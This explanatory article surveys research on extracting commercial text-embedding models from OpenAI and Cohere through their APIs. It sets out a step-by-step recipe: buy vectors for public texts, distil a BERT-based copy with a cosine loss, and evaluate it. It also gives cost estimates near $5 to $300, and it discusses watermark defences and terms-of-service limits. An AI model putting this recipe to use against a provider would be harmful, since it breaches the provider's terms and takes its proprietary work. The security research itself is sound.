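# Stealing commercial text-embedding models through their APIs

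## What an embedding service sells and how it can be copied

A text-embedding model turns a piece of text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Training makes the vectors of related texts point in similar directions. For example, the vectors for "how do I reset my password" and "recovering a locked account" end up close together, although the two phrases share no words. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots that look up documents before answering all use such vectors. OpenAI, Cohere and Google keep their commercial embedding models on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send text and receive vectors.

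Those vectors can also serve as training data. A customer who saves enough of them can train a local model to produce nearly the same vector for the same text, and then stop paying. Security researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly as an attack that replicates what a target model does. The model behind the API is called the victim and the local model is called the copy, though papers also call it a "thief", "student", "surrogate" or "substitute".

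### Searching with vectors

A company that wants to search its documents runs each one through an embedding model (also called an encoder) and stores the results. When a user types a query, the same model encodes the query, and the software returns the documents whose vectors lie closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product (multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results) and ‖a‖ is the length of a. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, −1 opposite directions. OpenAI and Cohere return vectors of length 1, so the denominator drops out and the cosine equals the dot product. The squared distance between two such vectors then depends on the cosine alone:

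‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 (a · b) = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

When two vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8 and a squared distance of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.8. Sorting documents by smallest distance therefore gives the same list as sorting them by largest cosine. If a copy's vectors also have length 1, training it to reduce the squared distance to the victim's vectors is equivalent to training it to raise the cosine.

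The identity also helps estimate how much an error in a copy's vector can change a document's score. If the copy's vector for a query has a cosine of 0.9 with the victim's, the squared distance between them is 0.2 and the distance is about 0.45, so no document's score can move by more than about 0.45. In 1,024 dimensions, an error in a random direction would typically move a score by only about 0.014. But real errors are not random, and the scores of neighbouring documents in a result list may differ by less than 0.014 anyway, so a copy can be close to its victim on average and still reorder the top results.

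Vectors from different models are not comparable, even when they have the same number of entries, because each model maps text to vectors differently. A customer who has encoded millions of documents with one company's model must keep buying query vectors from that company or encode every document again with another model. With a good copy of the company's model, the customer can encode only the queries and search the existing document vectors (query-only use).

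### What the customer pays for and sees

Providers charge by the token, which is a word or fragment of a word. When *Can't Hide Behind the API* (Tamber, Xian and Lin, 2024) compared OpenAI's and Cohere's flagship models, OpenAI charged $0.13 per million tokens for text-embedding-3-large, which accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens and returns 3,072 numbers. Cohere charged $0.10 per million for embed-english-v3.0, which accepts up to 512 tokens and returns 1,024 numbers. At OpenAI's price, encoding a million passages of 100 tokens each cost $13.

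The customer sends text to the API and receives a vector, with little control over anything but the text. Cohere's API also takes a setting for the vector's purpose (search query, search document, classification or clustering). OpenAI trained its model so that customers can cut numbers off the end of a vector and lose only some of its quality. Neither company reveals the weights, the training data or the activity of the model's inner layers, so researchers call this black-box access.

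Tamber and colleagues list several reasons to want a copy besides saving money: faster responses, the freedom to adapt the model, and privacy, since queries no longer have to go to an outside provider. A competitor might want a shortcut to a model of its own. Someone trying to manipulate search results might use the copy to write passages that rank artificially high, expecting them to rank high under the original model too.

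### The procedure

Copying takes four steps.

1. **Choose texts.** The attacker needs plain text and no labels, which makes public collections suitable. One common choice is MS MARCO, a set of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. If the victim encodes queries and documents differently, the attacker needs both.
2. **Buy vectors.** The attacker sends each text to the API and stores the reply. Each text with its vector forms a text-vector pair, the unit of training data. The attacker pays for a pair once and can train on it any number of times.
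3. **Train a local model to match them.** The attacker seldom starts from nothing. The starting point, or backbone, is usually a pretrained network such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The copy encodes a batch of texts, a loss function measures how far its vectors are from the victim's, and the training program nudges the copy's weights to reduce the loss. Tamber and colleagues used the average cosine with a minus sign in front, −(1/n) Σ cos(tᵢ, sᵢ), where tᵢ is the victim's vector for text i and sᵢ the copy's. It reaches its minimum of −1 when every pair of vectors points the same way.
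4. **Test the copy.** The attacker runs it on texts that were not in the training data, preferably from other subject areas, and compares it with the victim.

At no point does the attacker have to know what any of the numbers stand for.

### How to score a copy

Search tests consist of queries, a collection of documents, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to which query. The most common score is nDCG@10, normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. It starts from a sum that gives less credit to documents further down:

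DCG@10 = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for ranks i = 1 to 10

where relᵢ is the relevance of the document at rank i, in the simplest case 1 or 0. Dividing by the sum for the best possible ordering gives a number between 0 and 1, which papers often multiply by 100. If a query has two relevant documents and a model places them at ranks 1 and 4, the sum is 1 + 0.431 = 1.431. The ideal, ranks 1 and 2, gives 1.631. The score is 0.88.

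Recall@100 is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first hundred results, regardless of their order. If six of eight relevant documents appear, recall is 0.75. It suits systems that pass a long list of candidates to a second, slower model for sorting. If a query has several hundred relevant documents, even a perfect model cannot score near 1.

Similarity benchmarks involve no search and instead compare a model's embeddings with human judgments. People rate how close in meaning the two sentences in each pair are, usually from 0 to 5, and the benchmark computes the cosine between the model's embeddings of those sentences. The model's score is the rank correlation between the ratings and the cosines. With n pairs and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. If a model orders four pairs as people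 do but swaps the middle two, Σ d² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Only the order counts, so a model whose cosines all fall between 0.7 and 0.9 can still get a perfect score.

### Doing the task well and giving the same answers

None of these scores directly measures whether the copy resembles its victim. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copied classifier's accuracy, the probability that it gives the right label, from its fidelity, the probability that it gives the victim's label, right or wrong. The two conflict wherever the victim errs, because a faithful copy repeats the mistake. Full equivalence, meaning agreement on every possible input, is much harder to achieve than either. The researchers constructed networks for which the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the network's width.

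A copy can perform nearly as well as the victim model on real inputs and still often give different answers on other inputs. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied a question-answering model by sending it Wikipedia paragraphs with nonsensical questions. On real questions, the copy scored 86.1 and the victim 90.6, on a scale where 100 means that every answer overlaps fully with the reference answer. On new nonsensical questions like those it had trained on, the copy scored only 59.2 when the victim's answers were used as the reference.

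For embeddings, nDCG@10 measures the first aim, and the cosine between the copy's vector and the victim's vector for the same text measures the second. A copy could achieve the first aim without the second if it returned each of the victim's vectors turned by one fixed rotation R. Rotations leave dot products unchanged, (Ra) · (Rb) = a · b, so this copy would rank every document exactly as the victim does and get the same nDCG@10. But its query vectors would be useless for searching documents that the victim had encoded. That would not matter to someone who wants a free search engine, but it would rule out query-only use. Training on the vectors themselves pushes the copy towards the victim's orientation, because the loss penalizes any rotation.

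### From classifiers to encoders

Early attacks on prediction services show how much information a reply can leak. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied classifiers that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's commercial platforms, as stand-ins for victims' models. One target was logistic regression, which returns a confidence p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)) for an input x of d numbers. The logarithm of p / (1 − p) is w · x + β, so each reply gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns w and β, and d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for them. On Amazon, they copied a digit classifier in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. When the service returned only class labels, attacks on some types of model needed up to 100 times more queries.

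Counting the numbers in each reply gives a partial idea of how much a copy can learn from it, even though an embedding model can't be solved as a set of linear equations. A label with three possible values holds at most 1.6 bits. A reply of 1,024 numbers lets an attacker measure the copy's error in 1,024 directions, and OpenAI's longer vectors triple that. The numbers encode overlapping information, so the advantage is smaller than the count implies.

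In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that this richer output makes encoders easier to copy than classifiers. They tested attacks on image encoders whose vectors had 512 or 2,048 entries. One victim, trained on 1.2 million images, supported 91.9% accuracy on a clothing-recognition test, and a copy trained with 200,000 queries reached 90.5%. Another victim had trained on 50,000 images, and a copy trained with 9,000 queries reached 76.9% accuracy, compared with the victim's 79.0%. These results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't establish it, because they compare the effort of the attack with that of training the victim, not with that of an attack that sees only labels.

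Krishna and colleagues had already found a case where receiving probabilities, rather than only the top label, hardly helped the copier. They copied BERT-based models for several language tasks, at an estimated cost of up to about $500 in API fees. For sentiment analysis, querying the victim with 67,349 strings of random words, at a cost of about $62, produced a copy with 90.1% accuracy against the victim's 93.1%. In a separate comparison that used Wikipedia text as queries, keeping only the top label lowered the copies' accuracy from 91.4% to 91.3% on sentiment and from 77.8% to 77.1% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. But this is weak evidence about replies a thousand numbers long, because a probability over two or three classes contains only one or two free numbers, so there was little to discard. The copies also began from the same public BERT as the victims.

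A company selling classifications can withhold its confidence values and still have a product, but a company selling embeddings has to return the vector because that is what the customer is buying. In 2023, researchers attacked sentence encoders they had built themselves, and in 2024 Tamber and colleagues targeted the live services of OpenAI and Cohere.

### Stealing, distillation and the terms of service

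Tamber and colleagues describe their method as distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. They trace it to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015, in which a student network learned from a teacher's class probabilities. Companies and universities routinely distil their own or openly licensed models. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was trained partly with a cosine loss much like the one above. Theft uses the same technique without permission, so an attacker can also learn what to expect from the results of permitted distillation, where the source model is called the teacher rather than the victim. Some permitted projects have an advantage over API customers because they can read the teacher's inner layers or start from its weights.

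Providers restrict copying through their terms of service. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids business customers to use output to develop AI models that compete with its products. It makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", such as embeddings, provided the customer does not distribute or sell them. A separate clause, which has no such exception, bans reverse engineering, defined to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". A firm that trains a private embedding model on OpenAI's vectors therefore seems to comply with the first clause, but it may breach the second if it sets out to reproduce text-embedding-3-large, even for its own use. The agreement does not define the boundary between these two activities. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* contained the same two clauses. A revision dated January 1, 2026 has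 since replaced the 2025 version, and it was still in place on October 21, 2026, when the archive ConductAtlas last captured it.

Google's terms for its Gemini models likewise restrict their use for building competing models. Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025) is stricter. It bars customers from using any output to build or train "a similar or competitive product or service", with no exception for private embedding models. It also prohibits benchmarking, so a customer would breach the agreement just by measuring Cohere's model against a home-made one, which is the fourth step of the procedure.

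## The first copies of sentence encoders, tested on classification tasks

A year after the attacks on image encoders, Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues copied sentence encoders in *Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend* (2023). According to Tamber and colleagues, each victim started from one of three public language models: TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT; BERT base, with 110 million weights; or RoBERTa large, a relative of BERT with about three times as many weights. The researchers attacked versions of these models that had been trained further on natural language inference data to turn them into sentence encoders. They tested the copies on a benchmark called SentEval.

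Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each example has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. If the premise is "a man is playing a guitar on stage", the hypothesis "a man is performing music" follows from it (entailment), "the man is asleep" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "the man is famous" may or may not be true (neutral). These labels make the data useful for training sentence encoders. One common method moves the vectors of a premise and an entailed hypothesis closer together and pushes the vectors of contradictory sentences apart. Contradictory sentences often share most of their words, so the encoder has to learn more than word overlap.

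SentEval, which Alexis Conneau and Douwe Kiela released in 2018, mostly measures how well sentence vectors work as input to a classifier. The tester leaves the encoder unchanged, runs labelled sentences through it and trains a small classifier to predict each sentence's label from its vector. The labels record, for example, whether a film review is favourable, whether a sentence is factual or subjective, or what kind of answer a question needs. The score is the share of new sentences that the classifier labels correctly.

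### Forty times fewer queries

At best, the attack by Dziedzic and colleagues needed 40 times fewer queries than the victim had training examples, and much less computation. An earlier version, *Stealing and Defending Transformer-based Encoders* (2022), reports the same ratio and specifies that the attack used only the returned vectors. Neither abstract gives the number of queries behind the ratio, the loss function or the SentEval scores, so they don't show how good the copy made with the fewest queries was.

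The two best-known English inference collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, together contain about a million sentence pairs. If a victim had trained on all these pairs, one-fortieth would be about 25,000 queries, or 50,000 if each pair counts as two texts.

A saving of that size is plausible, because each inference example gives the victim only a label, while each query gives the copier a whole vector. But the ratio makes the attack look more efficient than it is. If the training examples it counts are the inference pairs, it leaves out the most compute-intensive part of the victim's training, which was Google's pretraining of BERT on billions of words. A copier can download the pretrained BERT for free, just as the victim's builder did. The ratio also depends on how much data the builder used. If a tenth of the examples would have produced an equally good victim, the ratio would fall from 40 to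 4 without any change in the attack.

The saving was smaller in the earlier attack on image encoders. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) reports that the attack needed less than a fifth of the queries that training required. The losses used in the attack included mean squared error and InfoNCE, which is lower when the copy's vector for an input is closer to the victim's vector for the same input than to the victim's vectors for other inputs.

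### Copying OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002

In *Are You Copying My Model?*, Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023) trained copies on vectors from a commercial model, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, to test a watermark, a hidden pattern that would let a provider recognise a copy of its model. Later watermark studies have used the same attack as a baseline.

Their attacker has only black-box access, but enough money to keep sending queries. The copy consists of BERT with a two-layer network on top, which converts BERT's output into the 1,536 numbers of an ada-002 vector. Training reduces the mean squared error,

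(1/n) Σ ‖g(xᵢ) − eᵢ‖²

where g(xᵢ) is the copy's vector for text i and eᵢ is the vector that the service returned. Peng and colleagues also tried dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training. Copying worked best with no dropout in the added layers and failed when the rate rose above 0.4. They suggest that dropout made it harder for the copy to fit vectors so rich in information.

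Each experiment draws both its queries and its classification test from a single labelled collection. Shetty, Teng and colleagues repeated the attack on the same four collections in *WARDEN* (2024). Shetty did so too in a master's thesis, *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025), which also estimates the number of tokens in each collection.

| Collection | Texts and labels | Training texts | Test texts | Tokens | Accuracy with the service's vectors (Peng and colleagues) |
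|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | email subject lines; spam or not | 31,716 | 2,000 | 0.4 million | 94.7% |
| SST2 | sentences about films; positive or negative | 67,349 | 872 | 1 million | 93.8% |
| MIND | news headlines; 18 categories | 97,791 | 32,592 | 2 million | 77.3% |
| AG News | news descriptions; 4 categories | 120,000 | 7,600 | 7 million | 93.7% |

A copy therefore took between 32,000 queries (the training part of Enron) and 130,000 (all of MIND). The four collections together contain about 10.4 million tokens. Embedding them all would cost about $1.35 at $0.13 per million tokens, the price OpenAI later charged for text-embedding-3-large. The cost is low partly because the texts are short. An Enron subject line averages about 11 tokens and an AG News description about 55, whereas ada-002 accepts up to 8,192.

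The accuracies in the table are for OpenAI's own vectors, not the copies'. Peng and colleagues wanted to know whether a watermark would make the vectors less useful to honest customers, so they trained their classifier on the vectors that the provider returns. They did not report how accurate a classifier would be with the copy's vectors. Shetty and colleagues used the same measure and, without a watermark, got results within 0.4 percentage points of theirs on all four collections. The copies must have learned a good deal about the provider's vectors, since they reproduced the watermarks hidden in them, but this does not show how useful the copies were.

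Shetty comes closest to measuring the copies themselves, in a test that stopped the copier's training early. Accuracy on SST2 was 91.2% after 1% of the training, 92.1% after 10% and 93.4% after all of it. On MIND, it was 63.2%, 74.5% and 77.2% at the same stages. Shetty treats these as the copy's scores, which would put the finished copies within about 0.7 points of OpenAI's vectors on every collection. However, the thesis, like the earlier studies, defines accuracy using a classifier trained on the provider's vectors, and the copier's progress should not affect those. The service in this test also applied a secret linear transformation to OpenAI's vectors before returning them, so the target was not quite ada-002.

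A test with copies of different sizes has the same ambiguity. Shetty used the small, base and large versions of BERT, which have 29, 108 and 333 million weights by Peng and colleagues' count. Accuracy on SST2 was 93.2%, 93.4% and 93.0% respectively. If those are the copies' scores, accuracy barely changed even though the largest copy was eleven times the size of the smallest. If they are the scores of the provider's vectors, the size of the copy could not have affected them.

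### Objections to these tests

Tamber and colleagues, who went on to copy commercial search models, argue that the attack on inference-trained encoders left much unexplored. They call SentEval dated because it predates BERT. Results on SST2, one of SentEval's tasks, support them. The victim that Krishna and colleagues copied in 2019, a BERT model fine-tuned for sentiment, scored 93.1%, and a classifier using ada-002's vectors scored 93.8%. The gap is less than one point, although BERT dates from 2018 and ada-002, a commercial embedding model, was released four years later. A copy could therefore score well on this test without learning much of what makes the newer model better.

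They also object that the victims were tuned for natural language inference rather than general use. Inference data pairs one short sentence with another, but a search engine has to match a few words, such as "who wrote Dracula", with a passage about Bram Stoker that answers the question without repeating it. Copying an encoder tuned on sentence pairs is therefore weak evidence that the same method would copy this ability.

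Their remaining objection is that the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training data. The copy could start from the same kind of network as the victim, which might explain part of the resemblance, and the queries could come from the victim's training datasets. Customers of a commercial API usually know neither, but the objection is weaker when providers reveal clues about their models. Tamber and colleagues suspected that Cohere's model was a version of BERT large, because Cohere had published a BERT tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the model's vectors had 1,024 entries, the same number as BERT large's.

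The ada-002 experiments avoid some of these problems because the victim was a general-purpose commercial model whose architecture and training data OpenAI had not disclosed. But the tests were still simple classification, and the copier's texts still matched those in the tests. Shetty and colleagues assume that provider and copier use the same datasets, to isolate the effect of the watermark. That is reasonable for a study of watermarks, but a copy trained on headlines never has to encode anything else. *RegionMarker*, a 2026 conference paper by Yang, Cheng and colleagues, still used ada-002 as the victim, BERT as the copy and the same four collections.

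### Why a classifier can do well with faulty vectors

The simplest classifier for two classes computes a single number from a vector v, w · v + b, and picks the class by its sign. If a copy returns v + e instead of v, the number changes by w · e, which is zero when the error e is at a right angle to w. In 1,536 dimensions, 1,535 independent directions are at a right angle to w. Even an error along w changes the label only if it flips the number's sign.

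The classifier in the ada-002 experiments is more complicated, but its first layer computes only 256 weighted sums of the vector's 1,536 entries, so errors in at least 1,280 independent directions have no effect on the label. Search compares the query and document vectors directly by their cosine, without trained weights, and an error in any direction can change the score for some document.

Training the classifier on the copy's own vectors also corrects for consistent distortions. Take a query (0.8, 0.6) and two documents, A = (0.96, 0.28) and B = (0.6, 0.8). The query's cosine is 0.936 with A and 0.960 with B, so B ranks first. If a copy doubles the first entry of every vector, the cosines become 0.977 and 0.974, and A ranks first. A classifier trained on the doubled vectors can halve its weight on the first entry and assign the same labels as before. Such distortions can occur because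 a model trained with squared error tends to shrink the directions it predicts poorly.

Classification labels are also coarse. AG News has only four: world, sports, business, and science and technology. A copy that returned the same vector for every sports story could still label them all correctly, but a search using that copy for a report on one match would return sports stories in arbitrary order.

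Two of Shetty's experiments indicate how much distortion of the vectors classification can tolerate. In one, Shetty replaced the 1,536 numbers in each vector with a smaller set of numbers, each a weighted sum of 25 of the originals. In the other, Shetty added random noise with standard deviation λ to every entry and scaled the vector back to length 1. The noisy vector then has a cosine similarity of about 1 / √(1 + 1,536 λ²) with the clean one.

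| Vectors given to the classifier | Cosine with clean vector | Enron | SST2 | MIND | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 numbers, no noise | 1 | 94.8% | 93.4% | 77.2% | 93.0% |
| 500 numbers | – | 93.1% | 93.2% | 76.3% | 92.5% |
| 50 numbers | – | 88.1% | 84.4% | 67.5% | 85.1% |
| noise, λ = 0.01 | 0.93 | 93.5% | 91.4% | 70.4% | 92.3% |
| noise, λ = 0.05 | 0.45 | 84.0% | 84.3% | 63.2% | 83.9% |
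| noise, λ = 0.10 | 0.25 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 49.8% | 65.6% |

Cutting the vectors to a third of their length lowered accuracy on SST2 by about 0.1 points. With noise at λ = 0.05, the vectors pointed in a very different direction from the clean ones, yet the classifier still labelled 84% of the film sentences correctly, where guessing would get about half. MIND, the dataset with the finest labels, was the most sensitive to noise. At λ = 0.01, accuracy fell by almost 7 points on MIND and by 2 or less on the other three datasets. Search requires even finer distinctions, because it has to tell individual documents apart.

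Suppose that, in a search, a relevant document's cosine with the query is 0.05 higher than an irrelevant document's. By a rough calculation, adding the middle level of noise (λ = 0.05) to all three vectors would give the difference between the two scores a random error about three times as large as the 0.05 gap, and the irrelevant document would score higher nearly four times in ten. To reach the first page of results in a collection of a million passages, the relevant document has to score higher than almost all the others.

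These figures do not predict how badly a copy of ada-002 would perform at search, because a copy's errors are not random noise. Shetty also cautions that results might differ on tasks more complex than classification. But a copy that gets the labels right is good enough for a customer who only wants to sort email or headlines.

Classification accuracy is an even poorer guide to query-only use. Yang and colleagues shifted every number in the vectors by 100 positions, as a thief might do to evade detection. Accuracy on SST2 was 93.2% before the shift and 93.7% after it, but such a shift is a rotation, so it would rule out query-only use.

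## Copying OpenAI's and Cohere's search models: the method and the bill

Manveer Singh Tamber, Jasper Xian and Jimmy Lin, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, set out to copy the search ability of embedding models, which classification tests hardly measure. They targeted text-embedding-3-large and embed-english-v3.0, then the flagship embedding models of OpenAI and Cohere. Tamber and colleagues believe they were the first to steal embedding models for search. They posted a first version of their paper in 2024 and a revised one in 2025, and the two versions report different copies and different costs.

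The researchers told both companies about their success more than a month before posting the paper. They have not released the copies or the training code, though other researchers can ask for access.

### The texts

The training texts came from MS MARCO, which supplied 8.8 million web passages and 809,000 search queries. Some passages repeat the beginning or end of a longer one. The researchers deleted these shorter passages because their vectors would have added little to the copy's training. About 8.4 million passages remained.

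They then set aside 400,000 passages and 100,000 queries as a development set, which the copy never trained on. The researchers used this set to measure how far the copy's vectors were from the victim's, and they kept the version with the lowest loss. That left about 8.7 million text-vector pairs for training, of which only 8% were queries. For smaller attacks, they drew random samples of 100,000, 200,000 or 400,000 pairs, so the smallest sample would contain about 8,000 queries.

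### The network

A single network encodes both queries and documents. In the 2025 version of the paper, it starts from BERT base or BERT large. In the 2024 version, the copies trained on samples start from BERT base, and the copies trained on all the data start from Contriever, a version of BERT base that other researchers had trained further for search.

Cohere's API distinguishes queries from documents, so the input to a copy has to indicate which kind of vector to produce. Tamber and colleagues put "Query: " or "Document: " in front of every text. They did the same when copying OpenAI's model, although OpenAI's API doesn't make this distinction.

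BERT produces a vector for each token, but the copy needs one for the whole text. For a passage of 80 tokens, the last layer of BERT base outputs 80 vectors of 768 numbers each. The copy averages them entry by entry, a step called mean pooling, to get a single vector h of 768 numbers.

This vector is too short to compare with the victim's, which has 1,024 numbers from Cohere or 3,072 from OpenAI. A linear layer closes the gap by multiplying h by a table of trained weights W:

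s = W h

For OpenAI's model, W has 3,072 rows and 768 columns, or about 2.4 million weights, compared with 110 million in BERT base. Each number in s is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in h. The layer lengthens the vector without adding information, so the copy's outputs all lie in a 768-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional space. The copy can't match OpenAI's vectors exactly unless they also lie in that subspace.

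Query-only use requires the long vector s, because the stored documents have the victim's length. If the copy encodes the documents too, the shorter h can serve as the embedding. This isn't guaranteed to work, because the dot product of two long vectors is h₁ᵀ(WᵀW)h₂, which ranks documents in the same order as h₁ · h₂ only for certain W. Tamber and colleagues therefore compared the long and short vectors in the 2024 version, using nDCG@10 averaged over seven search tests. The copy of Cohere's model scored 53.3 with the long vectors and 53.0 with the short ones. The copy of OpenAI's model scored 51.3 and 50.6. (The paper prints 51.8 instead of 50.6, but four of the seven scores in that average belong to the test of query-only use.) Someone who copies OpenAI's model can thus store vectors a quarter as long with little loss in quality.

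### The loss

The loss is the negative average cosine similarity between the victim's vectors tᵢ and the copy's vectors sᵢ, −(1/n) Σ cos(tᵢ, sᵢ). The 2024 version of the paper added 1 to this so that a perfect copy would have a loss of 0. Adding the constant does not affect training.

This loss compares each vector only with its own target. A contrastive loss, such as the InfoNCE loss that earlier attackers had used on image encoders, also compares it with the victim's vectors for other texts. For text i, InfoNCE is

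Lᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(sᵢ, tᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(sᵢ, tⱼ) / τ) ]

The sum runs over every text j in the batch. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest non-matching texts. Contrastive losses are common in training search models from scratch, where nobody can supply the correct vector for a text and the model can learn only which texts belong together.

The simpler cosine loss worked better for copying. Tamber and colleagues report an average score of 52.1 with it, compared with 47.1 and 21.2 when training involved a contrastive loss. They caution that the temperature setting may have affected the comparison.

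To see how much the temperature can matter, suppose that a batch has 575 texts, and that the copy's vector has a cosine of 0.8 with its target and 0.3 with each of the other 574 victim vectors. At τ = 0.05, the fraction inside the logarithm is already 0.975, so the loss is close to zero and training has little left to correct, even though a cosine of 0.8 leaves plenty of room for search errors. At τ = 1, the fraction is only 0.003, but lowering the average cosine with the other 574 vectors by 0.1 reduces the loss about as much as raising the cosine with the target by 0.1. A faithful copy should instead match the victim's cosines with those other vectors. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the cosine loss works well without tuning than that contrastive losses are unsuitable.

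### Training

In the 2024 version, the researchers trained on one GPU in batches of 575 texts. They allowed up to 50 passes through the full set of pairs and up to 150 through the smaller samples. The attacker would buy 8.7 million training vectors once and reuse them in every pass, so the copy would process 435 million texts over 50 passes.

Tamber and colleagues found that a dropout rate of 10% helped, especially with little data, whereas Peng and colleagues copied ada-002 best with no dropout in their added layers. The two groups used different losses, networks and amounts of data, so there is no obvious reason to expect the same dropout rate to suit both attacks. Tamber and colleagues did not search extensively for the best settings, so an attacker who did might get a better copy from the same data.

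### The full bill

Tamber and colleagues estimate that the vectors cost $88 from OpenAI or $68 from Cohere, including those for the development set. Dividing by the price per token gives the amount of text:

- OpenAI: $88 / $0.13 per million = 677 million tokens
- Cohere: $68 / $0.10 per million = 680 million tokens

OpenAI and Cohere split text into tokens differently, but their token totals are nearly the same. The 9.2 million texts (8.4 million passages and 809,000 queries) average about 74 tokens each. Assuming about eight tokens per query, the passages average about 80.

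Copying a model costs less with short texts, because the companies charge by the token but return one vector of fixed length for each text. A million vectors from OpenAI cost less than $10 at 74 tokens per text, but would cost $1,065 if every text filled the model's limit of 8,192 tokens. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a copy trained on passages of a few lines may do worse on long documents.

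Training took about 104 GPU hours for BERT base and 268 for BERT large in the 2025 version, at a rental price of $0.74 an hour.

| Victim | Copy's backbone | Vectors | GPU time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | BERT base | $68 | $77 | $145 |
| OpenAI | BERT base | $88 | $77 | $165 |
| Cohere | BERT large | $68 | $198 | $266 |
| OpenAI | BERT large | $88 | $198 | $286 |

The researchers put the cost at under $300. In 2024 they said around $200, because their largest bill was $216, made up of $88 for OpenAI's vectors and just under $128 for 98 hours on a faster GPU at $1.30 an hour. The estimate rose only because they added BERT large. With BERT base, the cost of copying OpenAI's model fell from $216 to $165, because the cheaper GPU needed only six more hours.

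Switching the backbone changes the total cost by $121, compared with $20 for switching the victim model. If a provider doubled its price per token, the cheapest attack would cost $213 instead of $145, but honest customers would pay twice as much.

### Smaller attacks

An attacker who buys only 100,000 pairs needs about 7.4 million tokens, which cost about $1 from OpenAI and $0.74 from Cohere. Training in the 2025 version took six GPU hours and cost about $4.40, so the attack on OpenAI's model costs about $5.40 in total.

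That total excludes the development set, which has 500,000 texts, five times the number of training pairs. By the same calculation, embedding them at OpenAI's price would add about $4 and bring the total close to $10. A real attacker could use far fewer development texts, because a few thousand are enough to estimate an average cosine closely.

The table below uses the 2024 version to compare cost and quality at four sizes. Quality is nDCG@10 averaged over the same seven search tests, with the copy encoding both queries and documents. On these tests, OpenAI's own model scored 57.3 and Cohere's 58.4. The vector costs exclude the development set. The GPU costs assume $0.74 an hour for the three smaller runs and $1.30 for the largest, which used the faster GPU.

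| Training pairs | Vectors from OpenAI / Cohere | GPU hours | GPU cost | Copy of OpenAI's model | Copy of Cohere's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1 / $0.74 | 8 | $6 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| 200,000 | $2 / $1.50 | 17 | $13 | 47.3 | 51.2 |
| 400,000 | $4 / $3 | 33 | $24 | 47.3 | 51.9 |
| 8.7 million | $84 / $65 | 98 | $127 | 50.6 | 53.0 |

Most of a copy's score comes from the first few dollars spent. The copy of Cohere's model scored 50.0 for about $7, and spending nearly thirty times as much to get more data added three points. The copy of OpenAI's model gained 5.4 points from the extra data.

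Even these gains overstate the value of the data, because the largest copies started from Contriever and the others from BERT base. Tamber and colleagues say that Contriever gave slightly better results, but in that version they do not report a copy that started from BERT base and was trained on all the data, so the effect of the data can't be separated from the effect of the starting model.

The lack of improvement between 200,000 and 400,000 pairs for OpenAI's model is probably due to chance variation in one test. The copy's score on TREC-COVID, a search test about the coronavirus with only 50 queries, fell from 63.5 to 58.0, which cancelled out small gains on the other six tests. The API fee is also a small part of the cost of these smaller attacks, at about $4 of the $28 total for 400,000 pairs from OpenAI.

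### Buying from both companies

Tamber and colleagues also trained one copy on both models at once. They joined each text's two vectors end to end, making one vector of 4,096 numbers. Both parts have length 1, so the cosine between two joined vectors is the average of the OpenAI cosine and the Cohere cosine:

cos(joined a, joined b) = ½ [cos(a₁, b₁) + cos(a₂, b₂)]

Searching with joined vectors gives the two models equal weight. In the 2024 version, the joined vectors scored 59.6 on the seven tests, better than either model alone. The copy trained on them scored 54.0, one point above the copy of Cohere's model. Vectors from both companies would have cost $156 at the prices of the time. The gain is small, but with a copy the customer no longer has to pay two companies for every new text, which is the main inconvenience of combining the models.

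### Costs outside the bill

The bill covers one successful training run and leaves out failed runs and the trial runs used to choose the settings. The eight training runs behind the table of smaller and larger attacks took 312 GPU hours, which would cost about $340 at the same rates. Someone who follows the published recipe can skip most of the experiments.

The bill also omits labour. At $75 an hour, two hours of an engineer's time cost more than the cheapest full attack. Storage costs less, since 9.2 million OpenAI vectors take up about 113 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

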